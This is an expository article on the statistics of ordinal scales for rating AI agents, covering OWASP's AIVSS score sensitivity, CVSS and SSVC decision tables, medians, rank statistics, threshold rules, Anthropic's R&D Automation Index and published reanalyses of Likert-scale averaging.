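Three of the ten examples change band when the value of the middle rating changes. At 0.25, critical systems interaction falls from Critical to High and goal manipulation falls from High to Medium. Cascading failures also drops below identity impersonation, because it has four middle ratings and identity impersonation has one. At 0.75, memory manipulation rises from High to Critical.

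Some of these changes occur with shifts much smaller than 0.25. Memory manipulation becomes Critical once the middle rating reaches 0.58. Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap ranks at about 0.43. Goal manipulation becomes Medium below 0.33, and critical systems interaction becomes High below about 0.27.

Goal manipulation is the only one of the ten examples in which the agent has partial rather than full autonomy, and autonomy is its only partial rating. If a company lowered the value of partial autonomy to 0.25 and changed nothing else, goal manipulation would become Medium and no other score would change. Memory manipulation has partial ratings on tools, unpredictability and work with other agents, and raising the value of a partial rating to 0.75 on any one of these factors would make it Critical.

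Seven examples keep their band in all three columns, and six of those would keep it for any middle rating between 0 and 1. The seventh, cascading failures, would become High if the middle rating were below about 0.14. Memory manipulation, untraceability and goal manipulation are the bottom three, in the same order, throughout.

One pair keeps its order even if the middle rating has a different value for each factor. Orchestration exploitation and tool misuse have the same CVSS score, and the orchestrating agent is rated at least as high on every factor, so its score before rounding can never be lower. Critical systems interaction also stays ahead of memory manipulation whatever value the middle rating has, as long as it is the same for every factor, because both have six full and three partial ratings and critical systems interaction has the higher CVSS score.

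OWASP wrote these ten examples as illustrations rather than sampling real findings, so three changes in ten can't be used to estimate how often real findings would cross a boundary. A finding is most likely to cross one if it has many partial ratings, a low CVSS score and a total close to a boundary.

### How OWASP tells people to read the scores

OWASP recognizes part of this problem. It states that its scores are not interval data, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same difference in real harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and it warns, "Do not average scores across findings". It advises companies to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical, and to act on differences that cross a severity boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2.

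The warning applies only to the finished scores, not to the ratings that go into them. The sum of ten ratings is ten times their average, so calculating the score already involves averaging ordinal ratings. OWASP also uses "ordinal" in an unusual way, to mean that the uplift can put flaws in a different order from their CVSS scores. This is true of AIVSS, but it isn't what makes a scale ordinal.

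Reading the scores by band solves some of the problem. The swap between cascading failures and identity impersonation has no practical effect, because both stay Critical. But a score near the edge of a band can still move into another band, and readers are told to act on that difference. In the published scores, memory manipulation (8.9) is High and critical systems interaction (9.2) is Critical. Both are High if the middle rating is 0.25, and both are Critical if it is 0.75.

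OWASP also presents the system as unfinished. It calls the 0.67 for strong safeguards a provisional anchor, which it will adjust as companies report how well safeguards work. With strong safeguards, no flaw can now score above 6.7, so none can be rated above Medium, but raising the anchor to 0.70 would make the worst flaws High. OWASP could not use data on safeguards to decide where partial autonomy belongs between 0 and 1. It invites suggestions about the rubric and the weights, though, so it could address that separately.

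As a further check, OWASP ran a survey in December 2025 that asked its expert contributors to rank the ten types of risk. They put access control violation first, closely followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. But goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. Both results can be right, because the experts ranked whole categories and each score describes one scenario. For the same reason, the survey can't confirm the formula.

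OWASP takes the survey as support for a weighted score with many factors over a "purely ordinal list", because the average scores of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the possible range. But averages also end up close together when respondents disagree with one another, so a narrow spread is weak evidence about how the risks relate. Nobody asked the experts to compare partial with full ratings, although the 0.5 depends on that comparison.

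### The same dispute over CVSS

Security researchers had already argued about arithmetic on ordinal ratings in CVSS itself. In version 3, an assessor picks a category for each metric, and a formula replaces the categories with numbers and multiplies some of them. For example, a flaw gets 0.85 if attackers can reach it over the internet, 0.62 if they must be on a neighbouring network, 0.55 if they need local access and 0.20 if they must physically touch the machine. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues objected in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that the categories are only ordered and that the standard's designers had not justified the numbers or the formula.

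FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, used a different method for version 4.0, published in 2023. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups. Experts compared combinations from different groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups by severity. Experts also chose where in the ranking each band should begin. FIRST then spread the scores available in each band over the groups in that band, with small adjustments inside each group.

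This does not give CVSS equal steps, because a group's score depends partly on how many other groups share its band. But the order comes from judgements about whole combinations, so nobody has to decide in advance what one category is worth in units of another. In OWASP's survey, by contrast, the experts ranked ten types of risk, and the formula does not use their answers.

AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0 scores, subtracts them from 10 and multiplies the result, as if they were distances. The spacing of CVSS scores can therefore also change an AIVSS band. Suppose the flaw in the memory example had a CVSS score of 6.2 instead of 5.8. It would still be Medium and rank eighth of the ten on CVSS, but its AIVSS score would rise from 8.9 to 9.0, which is in the Critical band.

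*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool built around the AIVSS factors, avoids the arithmetic. It sorts CVSS scores and groups them into bins because they are ranked labels, and the distance from 2.0 to 5.0 differs from the distance from 4.0 to 7.0.

OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Spring and several of the same colleagues proposed SSVC in 2019 as an alternative to ranking flaws by CVSS score. The assessor answers a few questions by choosing among descriptions, and a table gives the priority for each combination of answers. OWASP plans to use SSVC together with the AIVSS bands, so the sum would remain in use.

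CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Spring's group developed SSVC, has drafted a decision table for AIVSS. One input is the agent's level of impact, which CERT/CC defines in words. At the highest level, a compromise would threaten public safety, critical infrastructure or the survival of the whole organisation.

Tables grow quickly as factors are added. One table for all ten AIVSS factors would need 59,049 rows, and somebody would have to judge each one. CERT/CC recommends combining the results of a few smaller tables to get the impact level. The designers still have to decide how much partial autonomy matters, but a company that disagrees could change individual rows, as it could with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy table.

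## Comparisons that ordinal levels support

When a company sorts software flaws with a decision table, the result depends on an agent's level but not on the distances between levels, so renumbering the levels doesn't change it. Several other comparisons are also unaffected by renumbering, and together they answer most of the questions for which people calculate averages.

### Comparing a system with another system, or with a level

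Ordinal levels can show that one agent is at a higher level than another, and this stays true under any renumbering that keeps the order, but they don't show how large the difference is. An agent at Level 5 of the user-role ladder is higher than one at Level 4 in the same sense that it is higher than one at Level 1. Agents at the same level rank equally, even if one asks its user for twenty approvals a day and the other asks for one a month.

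Ordinal levels support counting the agents at or above a given level. Of six agents at levels 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, four are at or above Level 3. Renumbering the levels does not change this count as long as their order stays the same, because the cutoff is renumbered too.

A policy is safer still if it names the level by its description. If Feng and colleagues split the collaborator role in two, the consultant would move up to Level 4. A rule about "Level 3 and above" would then also cover some agents that share the work with their user, while a rule about "consultant-level agents and above" would cover the same agents as before. Either rule would still put an agent just above the cutoff in the same class as the most autonomous agent on the scale.

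### Shares at or above a level

Recoding the levels doesn't change which agents are in each one, so the number of agents at a level stays the same. This count has a true zero, and each agent adds one to it. It is therefore meaningful to say that twice as many of our agents are at or above Level 4 as last year, but not that our agents are twice as autonomous.

The weakness is that somebody has to choose the level. For example, the fleet of five agents whose average rose twice was at levels 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 in January; 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 in April; and 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 in July.

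| Share of the fleet | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above Level 2 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| At or above Level 3 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| At or above Level 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Depending on the row, autonomy jumped in the spring, didn't change, or jumped in the summer. All three statements are true however the levels are numbered, so a company that wanted to look cautious could publish only the row that shows no change. Publishing the share for every level prevents this selective reporting and lets readers calculate an average with whatever step sizes they find plausible.

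### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes three measurements for the public to follow: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic built a prototype of the first, called the R&D Automation Index.

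The index takes its levels from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, following O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task. Epoch AI rated how far current AI systems automate each task, from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | The AI's part in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
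| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
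| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Raj reports in the Business Standard article *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above "collaborates", and none that Anthropic measured had reached "autonomous".

Renumbering the levels would not change the rise from under 1% to 26% in the share at "leads". If Epoch AI had numbered its levels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, "leads" would be level 8 and its share would still be 26%. Nothing was at the top level in August, so the share at "leads" was also the share at or above it. The two shares will differ once some work becomes autonomous, and the share at "leads" alone could then fall while automation advanced. The share at or above "leads" is therefore the one to follow.

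The figure depends on what counts as a piece of work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measurement from internal work records, including Slack messages, which don't come in units of equal size. If a team has ten tasks and AI leads three of them, AI's share is 30%. Splitting one of those three into three smaller tasks that AI also leads raises the share to 5 of 12, or 42%. Splitting one of the other seven into three lowers it to 25%. Epoch AI split tasks whenever the parts seemed likely to become automated at very different times, and says that other people could choose a different level of detail.

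New work can also change the share of work that AI leads without replacing any human work. If AI leads one of a team's 100 pieces of work, and the team then gives its agents 34 extra jobs that nobody did before, AI leads 35 of 134 pieces, or 26%, though people still do everything they did at the start. No published evidence suggests that this explains Anthropic's figures, but the share of tasks alone is not enough to rule it out. A share of working hours, or of a fixed list of tasks, would be easier to interpret.

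The ratings are also a weakness, because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

If more than 90% of the work was at or above "collaborates" and 26% was at "leads", more than 64% was at "collaborates", one level below. If a tenth of that work should have been rated "leads", the true share at "leads" would be above 32%. If a quarter of the "leads" ratings were too high, it would be about 20%. Neither error would erase the rise since February. A change in the rater's standards between the two months is a bigger concern, because the difference between "close direction" and "supervises" is partly a matter of judgement. To check for this,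 the same rater could grade records from both months, shuffled together and without dates, and people could grade a sample as well.

Even a perfectly rated index would measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

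### Medians and other quantiles

The median of a group is the level of its middle member when the members are sorted by level. Sorting requires only an order, so renumbering the levels without changing their order leaves the same member in the middle. If that member is at Level 4 ("approver") and Level 4 is renumbered as 5, the median becomes 5 and still means "approver".

Fleet A, with five agents at Level 3, has a median of 3. Fleet B, with two agents at Level 1 and three at Level 4, has a median of 4. Fleet B's median stays higher under any renumbering that keeps the levels in the same order, whereas fleet A's higher average disappeared when we renumbered the levels.

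Other quantiles work the same way. The lower quartile is the lowest level that at least a quarter of the group is at or below, and it is 3 for fleet A and 1 for fleet B. Fleet A therefore has the higher lower quartile and fleet B the higher median, and renumbering the levels in the same order changes neither result. This happens because fleet B has more agents that run without feedback than fleet A, and also more that do only what the user dictates. Someone concerned with the typical agent would use the median, while someone concerned with the least autonomous quarter of the fleet would use the lower quartile.

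A group with an even number of members has two middle agents, and the usual practice of averaging their levels makes the median depend on the distances between levels again. Four agents at Levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a median of 3, the same as four agents at Level 3. If the levels are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the first group's median becomes 3.5, while the second's stays at 3. Analysts can avoid this by always taking the lower of the two middle levels, or always the higher. In this example, the lower puts the first group behind the second and the higher puts it ahead, so analysts should choose the rule before seeing the data. They can also report that the middle of the first group lies between collaborator (Level 2) and approver (Level 4).

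A median can stay the same despite large changes in a fleet. If two Level 3 agents in a fleet at levels 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 move to Level 5, the median is still 3. A median can also jump because of a single agent. In a fleet at levels 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, promoting one Level 2 agent to Level 4 raises the median from 2 to 4.

Anthropic's index shows the same jumpiness. In August the median was "collaborates", since more than half of the work was at or above that level and less than half was at "leads". The upper quartile, the lowest level that at least three quarters of the work is at or below, was "leads", because only 74% of the work was below it. A drop of just two points in the share of work Claude led, from 26% to 24%, would have lowered the upper quartile to "collaborates".

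### The chance that one group's member outranks another's

Another way to compare two groups is to draw one member at random from each and ask which is at the higher level. Doing this for every possible pair gives Cliff's delta, named after the psychologist Norman Cliff:

$$\delta = P(A > B) - P(B > A).$$

Here $P(A > B)$ is the share of pairs in which group A's member has the higher level. Delta runs from −1, when B's member is always higher, to 1, when A's member is always higher. Because delta depends only on which member of each pair is higher, order-preserving recoding of the levels doesn't change it.

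Pairing each agent in fleet A with each agent in fleet B gives 25 pairs. Fleet A's agent has the higher level in the 10 pairs that include one of fleet B's Level 1 agents, and fleet B's agent has the higher level in the other 15. Delta is therefore 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which favours fleet B. When one group stochastically dominates another, delta and the average always favour the same group.

The Mann–Whitney test, a standard test for ordered data, starts from the same tally, counting a tie as half a win. It gives the probability of a tally at least this lopsided if both groups were random samples from the same population. This guards against reading too much into a small sample, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

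Delta alone doesn't show how many pairs are tied, which on a short ladder can be most of them. Suppose two teams each have nine agents at Level 3 and a tenth agent, which is at Level 4 in the first team and Level 2 in the second. Of the 100 pairs, the first team wins 19, loses none and ties 81, for a delta of 0.19. Two groups with no ties, where one wins 119 of 200 pairs and the other wins 81, have the same delta. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties is better than publishing delta alone.

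A more serious defect appears with three groups. Let fleet D have three agents at Level 2 and two at Level 5.

| Comparison | Pairs won by the first fleet | Pairs won by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet B against fleet A | 15 | 10 |
| Fleet A against fleet D | 15 | 10 |
| Fleet D against fleet B | 16 | 9 |

An agent from B will probably outrank one from A, an agent from A will probably outrank one from D, and an agent from D will probably outrank one from B. All three statements are meaningful and true, but they form a circle, so delta can't be used to rank a list of companies. Ranking by average never produces a circle, whatever numbers we choose for the levels. Ranking by median doesn't either, and here it puts B first, then A, then D.

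### Levels and outcomes

Often the levels matter because of something else, such as whether more autonomous agents cause more incidents. Rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together. Kendall's tau takes every pair of agents and checks whether the one at the higher level also had more incidents. If no pairs tie, tau is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

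Suppose five agents at Levels 1 to 5 cause 0, 2, 1, 4 and 30 incidents in a month. In nine of the ten possible pairs, the higher-level agent had more incidents. The exception is the pair at Levels 2 and 3. Kendall's tau is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The Pearson correlation is 0.77 with the published numbers and 0.90 if we renumber the levels as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Spearman's rho, a common alternative to tau, applies the Pearson formula to ranks, which this renumbering doesn't change.

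Tau would also be 0.8 if the top agent had caused 5 incidents instead of 30. It ignores the size of differences between incident counts, which is meaningful, as well as the distances between levels, which are doubtful. Tau also detects only a steady rise or fall. If the five agents had caused 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 incidents, perhaps because users at the middle level trust the agent too much to watch it closely, tau would be zero even though the level clearly matters.

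A table of incidents for each level avoids both problems. "Agents at Level 5 caused 30 incidents a month and agents at Level 4 caused 4" is meaningful because the arithmetic applies to incidents, and the levels only sort the agents into groups. This is a weaker claim than "each extra level adds a certain number of incidents", which would need a distance between levels.

### Threshold rules on several ladders

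Regulators and companies usually decide about one system at a time, and that system may be rated on several scales. A threshold rule sets a cutoff on each scale and requires an action, such as an outside review before release, when a system crosses a specified number of cutoffs.

This example uses the user-role ladder, the imaginary ladder of reach, and an imaginary ladder of irreversibility, which runs from actions a user can undo with one click to actions that affect many people and that nobody can undo. The lines are at Level 4 on role, where the user can no longer comment on the plan; Level 3 on reach, where the agent can act on systems outside the company; and Level 4 on irreversibility, where the agent can do things that nobody can undo. Bold marks a crossed line.

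| Agent | Role | Reach | Irreversibility | Any line | At least two of three | All lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | **5** | 1 | 2 | Review | No | No |
| Booking | 3 | **4** | **4** | Review | Review | No |
| Trading | **4** | **3** | **4** | Review | Review | Review |
| Research | 3 | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |

None of these results depends on a common scale. If the designer of the reach ladder had numbered its levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the line about outside systems would be at 6, the booking agent at 8 and the trading agent at 6. Every cell in the last three columns would stay the same, because each line is renumbered along with its ladder. "At least two of three" does involve counting, but only of crossed lines, which are yes-or-no answers.

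The rule "Review any agent whose highest level on any ladder is 5" is much more fragile than the rules it resembles, because it treats a 5 on reach as equivalent to a 5 on role. This is the common-scale assumption. On the original numbers, the rule selects only the filing agent, which works unsupervised in a single folder. If the reach ladder is numbered in twos, and the rule is changed to "5 or more" because reach no longer has a 5, it also selects the booking and trading agents. Using a separate cutoff for each ladder would make the rule stable.

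Threshold rules are consistent with the theorem that no symmetric composite survives a separate recoding of each ladder, because the theorem covers only rules that use nothing about a level except its place in the order. The person who writes a threshold rule also reads the descriptions of the levels and decides which one matters on each ladder, and recoding does not change that decision.

The choice between "any" and "all" should depend on the harm. If an unsupervised agent is a problem by itself, one crossed line is enough. If the harm requires an agent to be unsupervised, to reach outside systems and to do something permanent, "all" fits better. Suppose 20% of agents cross each of the three lines, and crossing one makes an agent no more or less likely to cross another. Then "any" catches 49% of agents, "at least two of three" catches 10%, and "all" catches 0.8%. These figures are closer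 together when the same agents tend to cross all three lines.

Rules can also treat the lines differently, as in "no comments on the plan, and either outside reach or permanent actions". With three lines, there are 18 rules under which crossing another line never removes a system from review, not counting the two that review every system or none. Of these, only "any", "at least two" and "all" treat the three lines alike.

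Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles risks from more capable models, appears to use an "all" rule for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research by AI must be a plausible cause. If both conditions are required, a doubling of the pace that came entirely from extra chips would not count. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" it.

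An ordinal ladder can't settle whether Cotra is right. "Twice as fast" compares two amounts of progress, so the first condition needs a measure of capability on which distances are meaningful. The 26% from Anthropic's index is relevant only to the second condition, as evidence that AI does much of the research.

Threshold rules don't distinguish between levels on the same side of a threshold. The research agent in the table is one level below the threshold on all three ladders, yet it escapes review just as an agent at Level 1 on every ladder would. The trading agent, which only just reaches all three thresholds, is treated like an agent at Level 5 on every ladder, so the rules give no basis for reviewing one before the other. A developer who knows where a threshold is can also build an agent to fall just below it.

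A regulator can recover some of the lost detail by setting two thresholds on each scale, a lower one for registration and a higher one for review. If both tiers use the same rule to combine thresholds, every system that needs review will also need registration, so the tiers are ordered, although the systems within each tier remain unranked. In the example, lowering each threshold by one level would put the research agent on the register.

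## How much averaging ordinal levels distorts results in practice

People keep averaging ordinal levels partly because an average responds to every agent's level, while threshold rules and medians ignore many differences between agents. Psychologists and statisticians have defended averaging ordinal ratings since the 1950s. Some argue that the type of scale should not limit the choice of statistics, while others say the errors are too small to worry about.

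### Lord's football numbers

The best-known defence of such averaging comes from Frederic Lord of ETS, an American exam writer. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952), a four-page memorandum, he set out to dispel what he called a popular "libel" on test scores and most statistical work with them. A year later he made his case as a story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), which both sides of the argument have cited ever since.

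A professor believes his students' grades are only ordinal, and he feels so guilty about averaging them that he retires early. The university gives him a vending machine and a hundred quadrillion two-digit cloth numbers to sell to football teams. The numbers only tell players apart, so they are nominal in Stevens's classification. The professor shuffles them and sells some to the second-year team, then some to the first-year team. The first-years complain that their numbers are too low and that the second-years are laughing at them.

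The professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician compares the mean of the first-years' numbers with the mean of all the numbers in the machine and finds that a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance. The professor objects that nominal numbers can't be averaged. The statistician tells him to draw new samples and count how often their mean is as low as the first-years'. After many draws, this has happened only twice, and the professor concludes that somebody tampered with the machine.

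If Stevens is right, averaging nominal numbers gives a meaningless result. The argument against him is that the statistician averaged such numbers and learned something true, so Stevens is wrong.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reject the second step. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the professor's question is about the machine. A machine can be more or less biased towards low numbers, and the mean of its numbers measures that bias. Mixing the output of two machines in equal parts gives a mean halfway between theirs, much as mixing equal volumes of water at different temperatures gives a temperature halfway between them. Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove that this is enough for an interval scale, so the statistician followed Stevens's rules.

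The story justifies one use of average autonomy levels. Suppose an auditor claims to have picked 200 agents at random from a company's register, and the company suspects the auditor of favouring the more autonomous ones. Comparing the sample's average level with the register's is a fair test of the claim, because a large gap would be rare in a random draw, whatever numbering was chosen beforehand. But this tests only how the sample was drawn. It doesn't show that one company's agents are more autonomous than another's, which is what most people want an average to show.

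Lord seems to have accepted this distinction. Zand Scholten and Borsboom report that his 1954 reply to critics recommended nonparametric statistics for drawing unambiguous conclusions about a property that is at best ordinal. These statistics don't depend on the distances between numbers. The reply had only three citations by 2009.

### When the same numbers answer two questions

Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the type of scale depends on which property the numbers represent, not on the data alone. The same column of numbers can be on different types of scale for different properties, so nobody can choose a statistic by looking up the column's type.

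The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose starts at Level 5 and works down, so the number of rounds an agent needs is 6 minus its level. An evaluator planning a week's work can therefore average the levels without assuming anything about autonomy. Fleet A, whose average level was 3.0, needs an average of 3.0 rounds per agent, and fleet B, at 2.8, needs 3.2.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that modern measurement theory already allows for this. In that theory, the type of scale depends on both the property of interest and how the numbers relate to it, so the objection applies only to Stevens's early wording. The two sides agree that whoever reports an average has to name the property it measures. Fleet A's 3.0 is on a scale with equal steps if it counts evaluation rounds, but if it measures autonomy, the steps can be treated as equal only if somebody can show that the roles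 are equally far apart.

### Partial knowledge of the steps

Velleman and Wilkinson also object that real data don't always fit Stevens's types. Larroulet Philippi (2021) raises a similar worry in *On Measurement Scales*. A researcher may know that the steps on a scale are unequal but that no step is three or more times as large as any other. Such a scale is more than ordinal but less than interval. Many of the recodings that an ordinal scale permits would contradict what the researcher knows, so testing a result against all of them is too strict.

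He then argues that if the steps between levels are equal, a higher computed average guarantees that a group really is higher on average than another. The more unequal the steps, the weaker this evidence becomes, but it disappears only if they are wildly unequal. Somebody who calls a scale ordinal claims to know nothing about the size of the steps. On this argument, a complete ban on treating averages as evidence assumes that the steps are wildly unequal, which its defenders don't claim to know.

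We can turn this into a check on any two averages. Suppose we assume that no step is more than $r$ times as large as any other. At some levels, group A has the larger share of members at or above the level, and at others group B does. Let $P$ be the sum of A's leads and $N$ the sum of B's. In the case least favourable to A, every step where B leads is $r$ times as large as every step where A leads, and A still has the higher average if

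$$P > rN.$$

The order therefore holds as long as $r$ is below $P/N$, which is about 1.3 for fleets A and B and 8 for fleets A and C. A researcher who accepted the limit of three could rely on the comparison between A and C but not the one between A and B.

Someone still has to justify the limit. The role descriptions in Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale don't supply one, and a limit chosen after seeing the averages would offer no protection.

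### Do other numberings give much the same answer?

A more practical defence of averaging is that the choice of numbers rarely matters. Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich (1966), as Zand Scholten and Borsboom summarise them, argued that statistics that break Stevens's rules rarely do real harm because they tend to agree with the more cumbersome ones the rules permit. The sociologist Sanford Labovitz (1970) and the medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman (2010) also held that results barely change when the categories are scored differently. Roughly, the argument is that a researcher can score the same ordered categories in several ways, find that the scores correlate closely, and then use the simplest scoring.

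Close correlation is easy to get, however, because all the scorings put the levels in the same order. For five agents, one at each level, the published numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.97 with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and of 0.80 even with 1, 2, 3, 4, 20. Yet switching from the published numbers to 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 was enough to put fleet B's average above fleet A's. A high correlation across individual agents doesn't guarantee that the averages of two groups will keep their order.

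How often the order changes is therefore an empirical question. Psychologists have looked for cases where averages are misleading, and economists have counted how many published results would change.

### False alarms, misses and inversions

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, on which people choose among ordered answers such as "disagree" and "agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the answers as equally spaced measurements. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching materials, gives the number of articles as 68.

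Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the averages differ although the underlying quantities don't. In a miss, the averages don't differ although the underlying quantities do. In an inversion, the averages are in the wrong order. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how all three can arise when groups differ in spread as well as in underlying mean.

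The same effect is easy to reproduce for autonomy. Suppose autonomy is a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution in each group. Raters assign each agent the nearest whole level from 1 to 5, so every agent above 4.5 is rated Level 5.

| Group | Underlying mean | Standard deviation | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| X | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| Y | 5.0 | 2 | 4.23 |
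| Z | 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 |

W and X are equally autonomous, but their averages differ by half a level, which is a false alarm. W and Z have the same average although Z's autonomy is more than a full unit higher, which is a miss. Y is more autonomous than W but has a lower average, which is an inversion.

The distortion arises because the top level has no upper limit. The most autonomous agents in a widely spread group count only as 5s, however far above the boundary they are, while its least autonomous agents still pull the average down. Unequal steps don't cause it, because the boundaries between levels are evenly spaced here. Renumbering the levels in the same order wouldn't remove the false alarm, because W's share of agents at or above each level is at least as large as X's. If all the groups had the same spread, a group with a higher underlying mean would always have a higher average.

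Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal ratings doesn't reduce the problem. This matters for composite scores. If each of ten ladders has a top level that covers a wide range, the errors on all ten can be in the same direction, in which case adding the scores won't cancel them.

They recommend ordered-probit models, which treat the levels as ordered categories and estimate where the boundaries between them lie. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on such models, with software for the statistical language R, and warn that the usual practice may lead to serious errors. Rank-based methods underestimate the information in the data, according to *Ordinal Models*.

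Examples built to produce errors can't show how common those errors are. The groups in the table above are close to the top of the scale, and one has a spread four times as wide as another's. If the groups had been in the middle of the scale with similar spreads, their average levels would have been close to the underlying means.

### How uneven the steps are on survey scales

According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, the economists Bond and Lang argued in a 2019 paper on happiness surveys that renumbering the answers in some way that keeps their order can reverse virtually any finding based on Likert scales.

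Bell-shaped distributions show why this is hard to escape. Suppose a quantity $x$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in a group. Replacing every $x$ with $e^{cx}$, where $c$ is positive, keeps the order and stretches the top of the scale. The group's new mean is

$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

A wide spread now raises the mean. If group A has the higher original mean and group B the wider spread, B overtakes A once

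$$c > \frac{2(\mu_A - \mu_B)}{\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2}.$$

With means of 3.0 and 2.8 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the threshold for $c$ is 0.53, which makes each unit of the scale worth about 1.7 times the unit below it. If A has the wider spread instead, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order. A reversal is impossible only when the spreads are exactly equal, which they rarely are in real groups.

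Whether averaging is a problem in practice depends on how uneven the steps between levels could realistically be. Kaiser and Lepinteur's index of unevenness, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.2 for a five-level scale whose top step is twice as large as each of the others, and 0.5 if the top step is five times as large. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 gives an index of 0.27.

Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States in April 2026 to find out how people space the answers on a real scale. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven answers seemed to them. The sliders started in random positions, which would give an average unevenness of about 0.3 if nobody moved them. Kaiser and Lepinteur kept the 883 people who passed two checks and corrected for respondents adjusting the sliders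 half-heartedly. They treated the spacing as perfectly even for anyone who confirmed that they had intended equal gaps.

The average was 0.17. About 36% of respondents wanted equal steps, roughly another third were below 0.2, and a small minority were above 0.5. The differences between people had little to do with age, income or other characteristics.

People may space the numerals from 0 to 10 evenly just because numerals look evenly spaced, so the study's other methods are a useful check. In one, a random part of the sample was told to treat the scale as evenly spaced, and comparing their answers with everyone else's gave an unevenness of 0.12. In another, people rated their own height and weight on a scale and then reported the actual figures, which gave 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. In a separate British survey, people were asked directly about the size of each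 gap, and their answers gave 0.12. The steps are only mildly unequal by every method.

### Re-running 73 published papers

Kaiser and Lepinteur then searched thirty leading economics journals from January 2010 to May 2025 for papers on life satisfaction or happiness. They found 97 that qualified and could reproduce 73. These 73 papers contain 1,610 regressions and 28,522 estimated effects, most of which are for background variables such as age and don't appear in the papers. For each effect, they looked for the least uneven recoding that would reverse its sign.

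| What a recoding can do | Any recoding in the same order | Unevenness of 0.15 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of an effect (all effects) | 60% | 25% |
| Make a significant main result insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| Make an insignificant main result significant | 60% | 30% |

Bond and Lang were therefore right that many results depend on the numbering. But the effects on which the papers base their conclusions depend on it much less than the effects of background variables do. Almost none of these effects that were significant at the 5% level changed sign under a recoding as mild as the ones people seem to use.

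Results near the significance threshold were fragile. About 85% of those with a $p$-value between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance at an unevenness of 0.15 to 0.20. Of the results with a $p$-value below 0.001, 95% stayed below 0.05 under any recoding. Estimates from natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a policy reform creates the comparison, were also harder to reverse.

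The problem extends beyond happiness. In 16 papers from the five leading economics journals, some recoding could reverse 58% of the effects on trust, 56% on attitudes to risk and 44% on political preferences. The figure for happiness and life satisfaction in the same journals was 41%.

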